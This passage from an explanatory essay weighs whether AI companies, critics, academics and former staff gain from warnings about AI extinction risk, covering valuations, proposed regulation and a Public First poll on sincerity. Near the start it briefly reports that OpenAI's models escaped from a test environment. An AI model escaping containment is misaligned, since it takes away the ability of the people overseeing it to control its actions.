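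The summer's incidents partly support Mensch. The misunderstanding behind Anthropic's incidents looks much more like ordinary carelessness than a machine escaping human control. OpenAI's models did escape, but he could fairly reply that OpenAI built the environment they escaped from.

Mistral has a commercial interest in making this argument. The News International's *Mistral AI new model beats Chinese competitors in cybersecurity, claims CEO* reports that the company raised €3 billion that September at a valuation of €21 billion, and that it presents itself as a safer, European alternative to its rivals. Customers who see OpenAI and Anthropic as negligent may buy from Mistral instead.

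### What the companies could gain

AI companies can profit from alarm through publicity, because a company that says its model could be dangerous also implies that it is powerful. OpenAI and Anthropic had both confidentially filed for an initial public offering, each aiming for a valuation of close to $1 trillion. Estado de Minas reported that some people in the industry therefore accused them of seeking attention.

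OpenAI then postponed its offering, citing concerns about AI safety. This is hard to reconcile with a plan to frighten investors into buying, although companies delay share sales for many reasons and usually announce a flattering one. The alarm may also put off customers, since some people told Opinium they had cut back on AI because of it.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) explains that AI companies struggle to sound sincere when they warn of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars on faster development. Critics see this as hypocrisy or "fear-based marketing". But the companies' staff work with models weeks before the public sees them, so their warnings may describe progress that outsiders can't yet see. Outsiders can't tell an honest warning from an exaggerated one without access to the same models, which supports Darren Jones's case for independent checks.

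AI companies can also profit from regulation. On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national AI safety rules, according to Reuters. Rules often cost large companies a smaller share of their revenue than small ones. If every developer had to pay £20 million a year for a licence, the fee would be 0.1% of revenue for a company with revenue of £20 billion, but 10% for one with £200 million. National rules in the United States might also replace stricter state laws. California politicians were tightening their state's laws in September, and the Romanian broadcaster Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* reported that the governor had ordered officials to consider a compulsory off switch for the most advanced models.

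Whether regulation protects the leading companies depends on which developers it covers. Requiring every developer to hold a licence would protect the leaders, but a pause on only the most powerful models would hold back OpenAI and Anthropic while Mistral caught up.

| Company | What it could gain from binding rules | What it could lose |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Protection from smaller rivals, and one national standard in place of different state laws | Time and revenue, if a regulator delayed its releases |
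| Anthropic | Protection from smaller rivals, and customers who want a cautious supplier | Its position near the front, if a regulator paused its training runs |
| Mistral | Time to catch up, if the rules covered only the most powerful models | A larger share of its revenue than its rivals, if the rules covered everyone |

The main British proposals would apply mainly to the leading AI companies. Labour's manifesto pledge covered only a "handful of companies", and Byrne's committee wanted a regulator that could pause their training or block a release. Anthropic or OpenAI would be unlikely to seek such rules as a way to fix the market in its own favour. That objection applies more to a plan announced on 15 September, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind said they were working on a body to oversee the risks of AI. Companies that design their own supervisor can write rules that they already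 meet and their smaller competitors do not.

Some people who dismiss the warnings also have money at stake. Trump called the risk of extinction a hoax on 14 September, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia and David Sacks, a former White House adviser, accused those who warn about it of exaggerating. A long pause in training would cost Nvidia a great deal in chip sales.

### What do academics and former staff stand to gain?

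Hinton has had financial interests in AI, but his warnings mostly go against them. He sold a start-up to Google for $44 million in 2013, and in 2021 he invested in Cohere, a Canadian company that develops language models. An investor in such a company would normally lose money if governments slowed the whole industry. He left Google before he began warning the public, so he had no employer's product to promote.

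Bengio and Russell have a different kind of interest. In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI, with about $30 million from donors. Russell's research centre at Berkeley has also relied partly on charitable grants. Public alarm could help both men raise more money, as it could help ControlAI, whose page about its British work does not list its funders. Research grants are much smaller than a trillion-dollar valuation, and both men could have earned far more by joining an AI company, but funding is still relevant when assessing academic testimony.

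Employees often hold shares in the company they work for, which makes resignations more informative than speeches. NDTV reported that Coxon left Anthropic before he was entitled to keep his equity. When Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI later said it would let former staff keep their shares. Either man's decision is difficult to explain as marketing for the company he left.

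Current employees provide weaker evidence because they still benefit if their company does well. According to Clubic, more than 1,200 staff at American AI laboratories signed a letter in late July calling for international coordination and slower development of the most advanced systems. A slowdown could reduce the value of their shares, or protect it by stopping new competitors from catching up. The number of signatories still suggests that the worry extends well beyond a few executives promoting their companies.

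None of this shows whether the warnings are correct. Coxon may have given up a lot of money for a mistaken belief, and a warning may be true even if a company profits from it.

### Do people believe the warnings are sincere?

In its September poll for Politico, Public First asked whether AI laboratory staff who say that AI will kill everyone believe it or are saying it to promote their products. Digi24 reported that respondents in all six countries, including Britain, leaned towards thinking them sincere. Clubic reported that 49.2% of French respondents chose sincerity and 25.4% chose marketing. Among French people aged 25 to 34, 34.2% chose marketing. In the United States, people who voted for Trump in 2024 were more likely than Kamala Harris's voters to see the warnings as marketing.

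Public First asked about staff rather than companies, and people who distrust a company may be especially willing to believe an employee who criticises it. This could explain why the British answer seems at odds with the dislike and distrust of AI companies that TechRadar reported. In the Public First poll, 53% of British respondents also preferred to let the country fall behind in AI for the sake of safety.

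Public First's question also made people choose between sincerity and marketing, though a warning can be both sincere and useful as marketing. Hubinger can sincerely believe that AI might kill everyone, and Anthropic can still win customers who think a company that employs people like him must be more careful than its rivals.
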